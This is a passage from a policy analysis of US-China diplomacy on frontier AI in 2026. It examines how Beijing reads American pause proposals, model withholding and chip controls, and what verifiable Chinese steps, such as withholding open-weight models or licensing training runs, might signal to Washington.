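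The administration kept to this combination through the autumn. In mid-September, Bessent said that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing shared risks, while the administration flatly rejected calls to slow down (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Later that month, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted even with Xi's. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that in November Bessent called for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", which leaves little room for an American concession without a Chinese one.

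The two positions are compatible if the talks are only about keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, since neither country has to slow down for that. They conflict if the talks ever cover the speed of development. If China negotiates only because the United States is ahead, the United States could use its lead to start talks, but giving up any of that lead by slowing down would weaken China's reason to negotiate.

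Beijing may instead be talking mainly because it fears an accident at an American lab, as the Center for American Progress suggests. If so, it is interested because the most dangerous models are American, and an American slowdown would give it something it wants. The talks also continued after Kimi K3 appeared to narrow the gap in July, which is weak evidence that China's interest doesn't depend on a large American lead.

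The Center for American Progress advised American officials to ask China directly whether it was open to mechanisms for pacing AI. The published outcomes of the autumn meetings don't show whether anyone did. Curi and Caputo report that in September China's foreign ministry pushed back against American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". This supports Bessent's prediction that the Chinese won't pause. But the ministry was responding to companies, and the most prominent of their proposals came with a request for tighter chip controls. The US government has never offered to slow down first, so we don't know how Beijing would respond if it did.

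## How China reads American moves toward restraint

The US government has never slowed frontier AI development as a matter of policy, so nobody has seen how China would react to that. Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars have responded to companies' proposals for a slowdown, to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, and to chip export controls. Their responses show which suspicions a real American slowdown would have to overcome, though Beijing might react differently to an actual sacrifice than to a proposal for one.

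### What Beijing has said officially

President Xi Jinping's statements are the most authoritative but the least detailed, and neither of the two remarks cited here concerns the speed of AI development. People's Daily Online (2026) paraphrased him as saying that AI should be an international public good, and at the Shenzhen summit in November he spoke of keeping it under human control.

The foreign ministry has had to be more specific because reporters keep asking. On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, the ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering", according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese original, quoted in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) on the news site Guancha (观察者网), is closer to "spreading threat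 narratives of every kind". The reporter's question had also mentioned Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security, so Guo may have been objecting to that portrayal of China more than to the idea of slowing down.

The next day another reporter asked for details, and Guo did not repeat the criticism. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo said that AI's rapid progress made it more important to strengthen safeguards against losing control of it. Guo added that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

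Amodei raised the subject again on 6 December, saying that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low" but that it was worth a try, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Two days later a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would agree to a global pause that outsiders could verify. The spokesperson Mao Ning did not say yes or no, but repeated much of Guo's September wording and said that China supported in-depth exchanges on AI safety at the UN and elsewhere, according to the business news service Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026).

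Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, described the September position as a rejection, but the ministry avoided either accepting or refusing a slowdown. Its vague wording could be a polite refusal, though Beijing also loses nothing by staying vague while Washington itself refuses to slow down.

After the September summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said in an interview that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). His call for brakes comes closer to supporting a slowdown than anything in the ministry's answers, but he wanted both countries to act together.

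State-linked newspapers, social media accounts and think tanks are much blunter than the diplomats. They sometimes reflect official thinking, but they can't commit the government to anything. University analysts explain their reasoning most fully but have even less authority. Most hostile interpretations of American restraint come from these sources, so they are better evidence of the suspicions Chinese leaders hear than of what those leaders have decided.

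### A company with shares to sell

The most detailed Chinese response to a pause proposal is *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), an analysis of Anthropic's June report by five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis emphasizes the proposal's timing. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May, filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, published its pause proposal on 4 June, and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June.

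The researchers argue that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its competitors and raises its valuation. The company's figures on how much of its code Claude writes support its warning about self-improving AI, but they also show investors how good Claude is. The researchers add that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and that Anthropic has said only vaguely that it is willing to slow its own work.

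Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) makes a cruder version of this argument in reply to the "2028" paper, in which Anthropic urged Washington to widen the American lead. The state newspaper accused Anthropic of belittling Chinese labs to promote itself, using political power against competitors and seeking government help with foreign sales. It cited job advertisements for geopolitical analysts paying up to $295,000 and an estimate that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's, and it advised the company to cut prices. The article never addresses the claim that a longer lead would leave more time for safety, so it is better evidence of irritation with Anthropic than of a considered view of American restraint.

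Much of this suspicion comes from the United States. The Fudan researchers cite David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who accused Anthropic of seeking government intervention to protect its position, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". The state-backed newspaper Global Times also drew on sceptics quoted by the BBC and The Atlantic. Chinese readers could therefore doubt Anthropic's motives without being especially hostile to the United States.

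The Fudan researchers treat even an expensive stand by Anthropic as part of its branding. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the Defense Department remove its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government then told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and declared the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. The researchers point out that the bans mainly protect Americans, so the episode gave Chinese readers little reason to think Anthropic would restrain itself for their benefit, even though a sacrifice that large should be a convincing signal.

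The commercial explanation would be much weaker if the US government ordered a pause. Labs would lose revenue from models they couldn't finish, and a company can't easily market itself with a halt it opposed.

### Intelligence work and inspection

The Fudan researchers also raise an objection that a government pause would not remove. The Financial Times reported on 5 June, the day after Anthropic published its proposal, that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. The researchers think this work makes Anthropic's call for a global pause on safety grounds less persuasive.

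This objection is more serious than the one about the stock market listing, because American intelligence agencies would keep their existing models even if training of new ones stopped. Chinese officials are increasingly anxious that Mythos could become a weapon against their country, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). If both countries paused, China would have to wait longer for its own model that could find the same weaknesses as Mythos.

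The researchers also doubt that anyone could verify a pause. Companies can train models inside private data centres, and outsiders can hardly detect improvements to algorithms. Nobody has established common standards or an independent inspection body. In May the Pentagon agreed with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks, which will hide more advanced work from outsiders. AI also changes so quickly that several generations of models could appear while governments negotiated.

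Anthropic had already conceded that AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons, so both sides agree on most of this. Few of the thousands of startups and open-source groups developing AI can train a frontier model, so the researchers are less convincing when they argue that these groups would make a pause fail. Even the Chinese food delivery company that surprised observers by getting close to the frontier used 50,000 chips, which would be hard to overlook in a country cooperating with inspectors.

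The Fudan researchers conclude that a pause based only on agreement among companies could become a rhetorical tool in the rivalry between states. Governments set the pace of AI for reasons of national security, and the researchers see no state that wants to limit itself voluntarily. They do not consider how China should interpret a government that did so anyway. The closest case they discuss is the US order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They joke that Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read Anthropic's proposal and decided to act in time. The order cut off foreigners but allowed Americans to keep using the models, so the researchers had little reason to see it as American restraint.

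### Freezing the ranking

Germany objected that Churchill's naval holiday would preserve British superiority, and Chinese commentators have made the same complaint about AI. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will want everyone else to slow down. Xin Qiang, of Fudan's Center for American Studies, argues more carefully in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) that rules for AI should not lock in existing advantages.

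Amodei was fairly open about this motive. Chen reports that he wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times article, quotes him as expecting his proposed measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The policy analyst Xiang Ligang told the newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

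If the United States slows AI development but keeps its lead, Chinese officials should barely change their view of American aims, because a hostile government could accept such a slowdown almost as easily as a benign one. A Chinese slowdown forced by a chip shortage is weak evidence of China's aims for the same reason.

Holding back a finished model has made an even worse impression. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos from the public to prevent misuse, but it gave access to selected companies and to the American and British governments. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations calls this an exclusive club meant to preserve American leadership. According to the Fudan analysis, about 150 organisations, including NATO, had access by June. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials have asked why China can't use such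 models for ordinary purposes.

Li concludes that China more urgently needs advanced technology under its own control. This is an example of the security dilemma, since a precaution that Anthropic presented as restraint gave an influential Chinese institute another reason to want faster progress.

### Safety as a cover for containment

Some commentators see safety as an excuse for a broader American plan to hold China back. A Global Times editorial accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from the governance of AI, according to The Straits Times. In June, People's Daily Online quoted Li Yan, a researcher at the same institute, as saying that some Americans stretch the idea of national security to justify containment.

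The experts Qi interviewed go furthest. They think the companies that want to slow down and the officials who reject a moratorium have no real conflict, because both want to keep China behind. Anyone who believes this will draw the same conclusion whether Americans call for a slowdown or reject one. But Ma also predicts that no company will actually slow down. If one did, it would disprove that prediction and could persuade people who wouldn't be persuaded by another essay or open letter.

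Chinese scholars can also point to three American administrations that have moved in the same direction, which makes one president's promise of restraint hard to trust. Cai Cuihong of Fudan told Guancha.cn that the first Trump administration restricted particular companies, the Biden administration restricted the whole process of building advanced AI, and the second Trump administration wants the world to depend on American technology. All three saw China as the main competitor. Biden's officials said they would protect only a "small yard" of critical technologies, but Cai says they kept adding to it.

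#### The two conditions for talks

On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, set conditions for "substantive" talks on AI with the United States. Bloomberg notes that the account often signals official thinking. It demanded that Washington first prove that American AI companies follow the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, presumably those Washington wants Chinese companies to follow. It also wanted all participants to jointly draw a clear line between genuine security threats and technological competition.

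The post claimed that the US government had repeatedly backed away from policing its own companies, and that American proposals for controlling AI would make China accept an order partly designed by those companies. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, similarly said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it regards AI as essential to its sovereignty.

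The two conditions in Yuyuantantian's post look more like an opening position than an ultimatum. Less than a month later, according to Ambassador Xie, the two governments held their first AI dialogue during Xi's visit, although Washington had not publicly met either condition. The post is still useful because it describes something Washington could do without first winning China's trust.

### A danger that China shares

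Chinese experts who suspect American motives are often worried about AI themselves. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage. But in the Tsinghua CISS report published in June, Xiao wrote that Chinese and American experts share similar worries, and that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. Xiao particularly fears that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher who once worked with Amodei, thinks companies exaggerate the power of their models to raise their valuations, but also wants people to take the long-term risks seriously.

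In the same Tsinghua report, Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Sun includes losing control of advanced AI among the risks they share. Even the Global Times editorial against Amodei argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely.

Officials have acted on some of these concerns. China released an updated framework for AI safety the same day Guo condemned threat narratives. According to Rao, the minister of state security published an essay that weekend on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Washington doesn't share that risk. A government mainly worried about its hold on power might control what AI systems tell people without slowing the training of stronger systems.

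Some leading Chinese scientists have supported firmer limits. In March 2024, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua joined Western colleagues in stating that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This limit would restrict the most extreme kind of automated AI research, but the scientists were not calling for China to slow down by itself.

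Other scientists with official positions oppose slowing down. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. His position seems closer to current policy than a pause does, since China already tests and restricts AI products while encouraging its companies to advance.

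### The stronger power's duty to go first

China has long maintained that the United States and Russia should make deep nuclear cuts before countries with smaller arsenals join in. In China's view, the two countries bear the main responsibility for disarmament because they have most of the world's nuclear weapons. This position reflects a complaint China also made about the 1963 test ban, that equal limits on unequal powers preserve the inequality.

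Chinese diplomats did not make this demand in their September and December answers on slowing AI. But Yuyuantantian's first condition follows the same order. It requires the United States to discipline its own companies before China discusses anything substantial. The principle also agrees with the models of reassurance, in which a state with a comfortable lead needs much less trust to move first than an exposed laggard does.

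What the principle would require of the United States depends on what is measured. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, cutting to China's level would mean switching off 90% of it, which no American government would accept. If the measure is a seven-month lead in models, a seven-month pause would be enough while China kept working. Washington would also want to know what China would do after catching up. China has spent decades with far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, but its AI labs are trying to reach the frontier, and the principle doesn't oblige them to stop there.

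#### Whether China would see weakness

None of the Chinese commentators discussed here says a pause would prove that the United States gives way under pressure, though American opponents of a pause might worry that China would see it that way. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade comes closest. He told Qi that talk of slowing down was a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had failed to give them an overwhelming advantage. But Li was describing companies, and he thought they were trying to keep their position rather than give it up.

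*Lost in Translation* (Garcia, 2026), by Zenel Garcia of the US Army War College, makes the worry more plausible. It examines a report on relations with the United States published in May by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research arm of the Ministry of State Security. The report describes a "strategic stalemate". The term comes from Mao Zedong's theory of how a weaker side wins a long war, in which that side uses the stalemate to build up its strength until the balance shifts.

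The Chinese text also speaks of seeking cooperation through struggle, which Garcia takes to mean that resistance makes a rival cooperate on acceptable terms. An official who thought this way could see an American slowdown as a reward for China's resistance to chip controls, and conclude that more resistance would bring more concessions. But Garcia doesn't discuss AI pauses, and thinks China's wish for stability is probably genuine. Chinese diplomats have not adopted the language of stalemate, so the idea may not govern how Beijing would respond.

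The United States could reduce this risk by announcing in advance how long a pause would last and what would end it. If American labs resumed on schedule after China ignored the pause, Chinese officials would have less reason to think they had forced a retreat.

### Steps that would be hard to dismiss

Chinese critics have unintentionally described what would make American restraint more convincing. Yuyuantantian wants public rules for American companies, Xin objects to anything that locks in an advantage, and the Fudan researchers want a way to verify restraint. The table compares possible American steps by these standards.

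| American step | Binds the leading labs by public rules | Shrinks the American lead | China could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company offers to pause if others do | No | No | No |
| A company withholds a finished model | No | No | Partly |
| The government licenses models under unpublished rules | No | Slightly | No |
| Congress passes safety, disclosure and audit rules | Yes | Slightly | Mostly |
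| The government halts training at all leading labs | Yes | Yes | Only with inspections |

Until now the United States has offered only the steps in the top three rows, so Chinese scepticism is not very surprising. Public safety rules would meet Yuyuantantian's first condition almost word for word and would reduce the American lead only slightly. They would be weak evidence of peaceful aims, because a hostile government would also want its own labs to be safe. But Beijing would find it awkward to dismiss something that a state-affiliated account had publicly demanded.

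Meeting the second condition could also require little sacrifice. Cai suggests that the two countries agree on methods for testing whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build or whether AI agents depart from human goals. Neither country would have to reveal its core technology. If the two countries agreed on a list of dangerous abilities, Washington could show that it was restricting those abilities at home as well as in China.

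A halt to training would be far more convincing because the United States would be giving up far more. It would have to cover classified work, or Chinese officials would suspect that the labs had moved their projects to the Pentagon's networks. Inviting inspectors from an international body would help, and would fit the Chinese foreign ministry's repeated calls for a multilateral approach. The halt should also start without waiting for China, to avoid the complaint that the United States wants to lock in its lead.

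### What chip controls do to these steps

Chip controls make it hard to satisfy Yuyuantantian's second condition. Limiting computing power slows medical research as well as hacking, so China can reasonably say that the United States is restricting competition and not just threats. American officials can correctly answer that the same chips train models for both purposes, but that is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

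The controls also make an American sacrifice harder to see. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and stops training for three months. Without the controls, the lead falls to four months. If the controls have halved China's pace, the lead falls only to five and a half months, although the United States has given up just as much progress. American labs would have to stop for six months to bring the lead down to four. If they only slowed to half speed, the lead wouldn't shrink, and Chinese officials would see the frozen ranking that Xin warned about.

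Lifting the controls would be a dramatic signal, but selling chips to China at scale would probably shrink the American lead more than a six-month pause would. A more realistic option is to keep the existing controls and promise not to tighten them during a pause. Chinese officials would still resent the controls, but they would have no new restriction to cite as the pause's real purpose.

American chip controls have not yet made Beijing refuse all discussion of AI restraint. Mao Ning's published reply to the question about a global pause did not mention chips, though she answered on 8 December, less than three weeks after the latest American chip rule took effect.

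## How the United States reads Chinese restraint

China has not slowed frontier AI development either, so Americans have to judge its intentions from weaker evidence, such as its reviews of new models, a speech Xi Jinping gave in July, reported talks about restricting access to the best Chinese models, and its support for international rules.

### What China has done and offered

The reviews are the most concrete step, because a model has to pass one before the public can use it. Hajdari notes that they cover safety and content but not changes a developer makes after release. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) add that loss of control over AI is largely absent from the labs' priorities,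 though some Chinese safety institutions are starting to take it seriously. A review can delay a release, but the lab can train its next model while it waits.

At the same conference, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for better measures to "forestall loss of control". But he also encouraged open-source AI and compared Chinese AI to a "fine steed" that gallops "with both speed and stability", according to the full text in Sheehan (2026), *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*. He asked for better control of AI but did not suggest slowing it down.

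Limits on open-weight releases are still a possibility, not a policy. In June and early July, the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. These proposals seem to reflect a desire to protect a valuable asset more than worry about what the models might do.

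Analysts quoted in Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) warned that the rules might soon change. Yet lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models. The leaders may not have known about the plans, officials may have disagreed among themselves, or the restrictions under discussion may have been narrower than a general ban. Any such restrictions would limit who can use Chinese models without limiting training.

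China does support international rules, but mostly for purposes other than slowing AI development. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 founding members, is meant to help developing countries with training and infrastructure, which would spread AI faster. Several people Graylin met also supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a standard would slow development only if labs that failed a test had to stop. China's 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons and the November understanding on military AI restrict particular uses of AI.

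No Chinese official quoted on the subject has offered a pause, and the foreign ministry has neither accepted nor refused one.

### The case for taking China at its word

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, has collected many of these statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo updated in July. The memo presents them as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". Its examples include Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries" and a 2023 speech in which China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

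MIRI's evidence for Xi's personal views got stronger between the April and July versions of its memo. The April version relied on the 2024 nuclear pledge and an article in The Economist that interpreted a party document listing AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters. The July version replaces the article with a quotation from Xi's Shanghai speech, so readers no longer have to rely on a journalist's interpretation. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, calls it Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

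The July memo quotes selectively, though. It includes Xi's call for "early warning and emergency response systems" but leaves out the galloping horse and the support for open source. Sheehan advises people concerned with AI safety not to read too much into "emergency response", because China's first technical document on the subject was mainly about harmful content. "Loss of control" is also ambiguous, and Chinese officials have used it to describe malfunctioning industrial machinery. But Sheehan considers it a striking phrase for the end of a speech, and expects it to help Chinese researchers who work on the problem.

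Few of MIRI's examples have anything to do with stopping. Zhang wanted people to be able to stop AI, which is compatible with never stopping it. Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, did sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but he can't commit the government to one. The memo makes a good case that Chinese officials have wanted joint rules for years. It provides almost no evidence that China would slow down first, and MIRI doesn't claim that it would.

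Others are similarly hopeful. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* finds Chinese leaders more open than American ones to sharing what they learn. Before the September summit, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA said Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on frontier model safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Triolo added that the two governments had not yet agreed on which models to test or how.

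### Less generous interpretations

Some observers think China talks about governing AI mainly to gain influence. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) treats the Shanghai speech as a challenge to American dominance. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told PBS, in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, that the new organisation could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China says in the DigiChina forum that popular open models give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Schaefer also expects stricter testing before release, so China can seek influence and still be cautious about AI.

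The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that artificial general intelligence is a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. It says success would close the gap with American companies and place the technology under the Party's rules. A government with those aims could sincerely want AI under control and still want to build it as fast as possible.

Graylin and colleagues describe a more hard-headed objection, that China's offers require little of Beijing but would have large consequences for Washington. The most common request from the people Graylin met was for the United States to take companies such as Alibaba and Tencent off its sanctions and export-control lists. Doing so would give China real capability in exchange for goodwill. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about China's motives but would still try a small, conditional removal, together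 with shared safety tests and a common vocabulary for AI accidents. Washington could judge each step by whether it gave the two countries a new way to check on each other.

If China's main aim were to slow the United States, it missed an opportunity in September to endorse the American labs' own calls for a slowdown. Chinese labs asked in Shanghai for more computing power, arguing that labs short of chips are more likely to cut corners on safety. A sceptic could reasonably call that an attempt to catch up, but it would not slow the United States.

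American politicians rarely discuss Chinese restraint, because most of them assume there won't be any. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reports that Senator Jim Banks and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, worried about China eroding the American lead. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University took a milder view in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), saying that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that forceful joint action is very difficult because both have also proclaimed AI's value for global competition.

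### Whether Americans dismiss it as weakness

In theory, Americans should find it easy to dismiss a Chinese slowdown as the result of a chip shortage. The public record doesn't show whether they would, because China has never announced a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to this argument in May, when he said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. No other American quoted here makes a similar argument.

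When analysts connect the chip shortage to Chinese behaviour, they usually do so to explain a lack of caution. Industry observers told Hajdari that many Chinese labs lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on making their models more capable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) suggests that the shortage also encourages open releases. A lab with few chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model, but people who download a model run it on their own hardware.

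Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that Beijing has become more interested in the safety of frontier models as Chinese labs have caught up. Officials treated the subject as a distant concern when the labs were further behind. If China talked about safety mainly because it was behind, that talk should have faded as the gap closed. But Lu doesn't know whether the change is sincere, and a country approaching the frontier has more reason to want a say in the rules.

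Americans have sometimes taken Chinese restraint at face value. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, treats this as a commitment and a possible basis for more cooperation. The Trump administration presented the November understanding on military AI as an achievement. These are poor tests of how Americans read unilateral restraint, though, because both sides made the same promise and neither gave up any progress.

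Vague Chinese statements have had a more mixed reception. Forlini reported in September that both presidents had rejected a slowdown, although the evidence for Xi's position was the foreign ministry's remark about fear-mongering. Nine days later, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi's remarks at the White House as indicating some openness to setting boundaries. Americans can therefore cite Chinese statements whether they expect China to race or hope it will cooperate.

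Americans might well be suspicious of a real Chinese slowdown, as theory predicts. If Beijing had announced a pause in November, American sceptics could have attributed it to the delays that Chinese labs already expected from the new chip rule.

### What China could do that its constraints would not compel

#### Withholding a strong open-weight model

Webster points out that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and evidently decided that the risk was acceptable. Stopping a comparable model would therefore be a deliberate choice, and it would hurt Chinese companies. Open releases bring them foreign users, investors and staff, and may steer business to Chinese cloud services. Graylin and colleagues found that foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese labs.

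A company might close a model out of caution, to charge for access, or because the government wants to keep the technology from foreigners. These motives should lead to different behaviour.

| Motive for withholding the weights | Foreign customers | Chinese customers | Independent safety testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of misuse | Restricted access | Restricted access | Welcome |
| Guarding technology | No access | Normal access | Unwelcome |
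| Earning more money | Paid access | Paid access | Tolerated |

Chinese legal experts have already proposed restrictions that mix the first two motives. At a roundtable in May, they suggested keeping the most sensitive frontier models either from the public altogether or from users outside China, according to The Straits Times. Withholding the models from everyone would look like concern about misuse, while withholding them only from users outside China would resemble the American order of 12 June, which was aimed only at foreigners.

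Outsiders would also need to know that the withheld model was capable. They can test an open-weight model freely, but they could test a withheld one only with Beijing's permission. Beijing could solve this by inviting British or American government testers, and the invitation would be persuasive partly because it exposed the model's abilities to a rival.

Even then, withholding the model from release would be good evidence that Beijing takes misuse seriously, but weak evidence that it would accept falling behind in AI, because the lab could still use the model internally.

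#### Leaving chips out of frontier training

Chinese labs could give up computing power they can use. Chips in foreign data centres, where Graylin and colleagues say Chinese labs do much of their frontier training, would be the easiest to check. The owners know who rents their machines and could confirm that a Chinese customer had stopped. But the November rule could cut off the labs' access to these chips, so giving them up would soon look forced.

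In early November, China was keeping out Nvidia H200 chips that would provide at least 60% as much computing power as Chinese firms then had in foreign data centres. Blocking them protects Huawei from competition, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing views the dangers of AI.

Beijing could remove that ambiguity by allowing H200 imports for serving customers but banning their use in frontier training. Huawei would then lose sales, so protecting it could not be the reason for the ban. Training a large model requires thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, while serving customers mostly doesn't. China could spread the chips across many small sites without those connections and let inspectors confirm the layout. The check would be imperfect because some newer training methods have a model generate huge numbers of practice answers, which loosely connected chips can do.

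#### A limit on training itself

China could also extend its review system from releases to training by requiring a licence for any run above a certain size. The limit would be informative only if it were lower than the largest run that a lab such as Alibaba could manage with the chips it has, because a higher limit would restrict nobody. Delaying Alibaba's next flagship model would reveal more about Beijing's choices than delaying one from Z.ai, because the chip rule may hold up Z.ai's model anyway.

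Outsiders could read the rule and roughly check compliance. They can reasonably estimate the computing power used to train an open-weight model from its size, which is visible, and the amount of training data, which developers often disclose. A lab could still train a larger model in secret and never release it. Detecting that would require access to data centres or their power and chip records, as it would in the United States.
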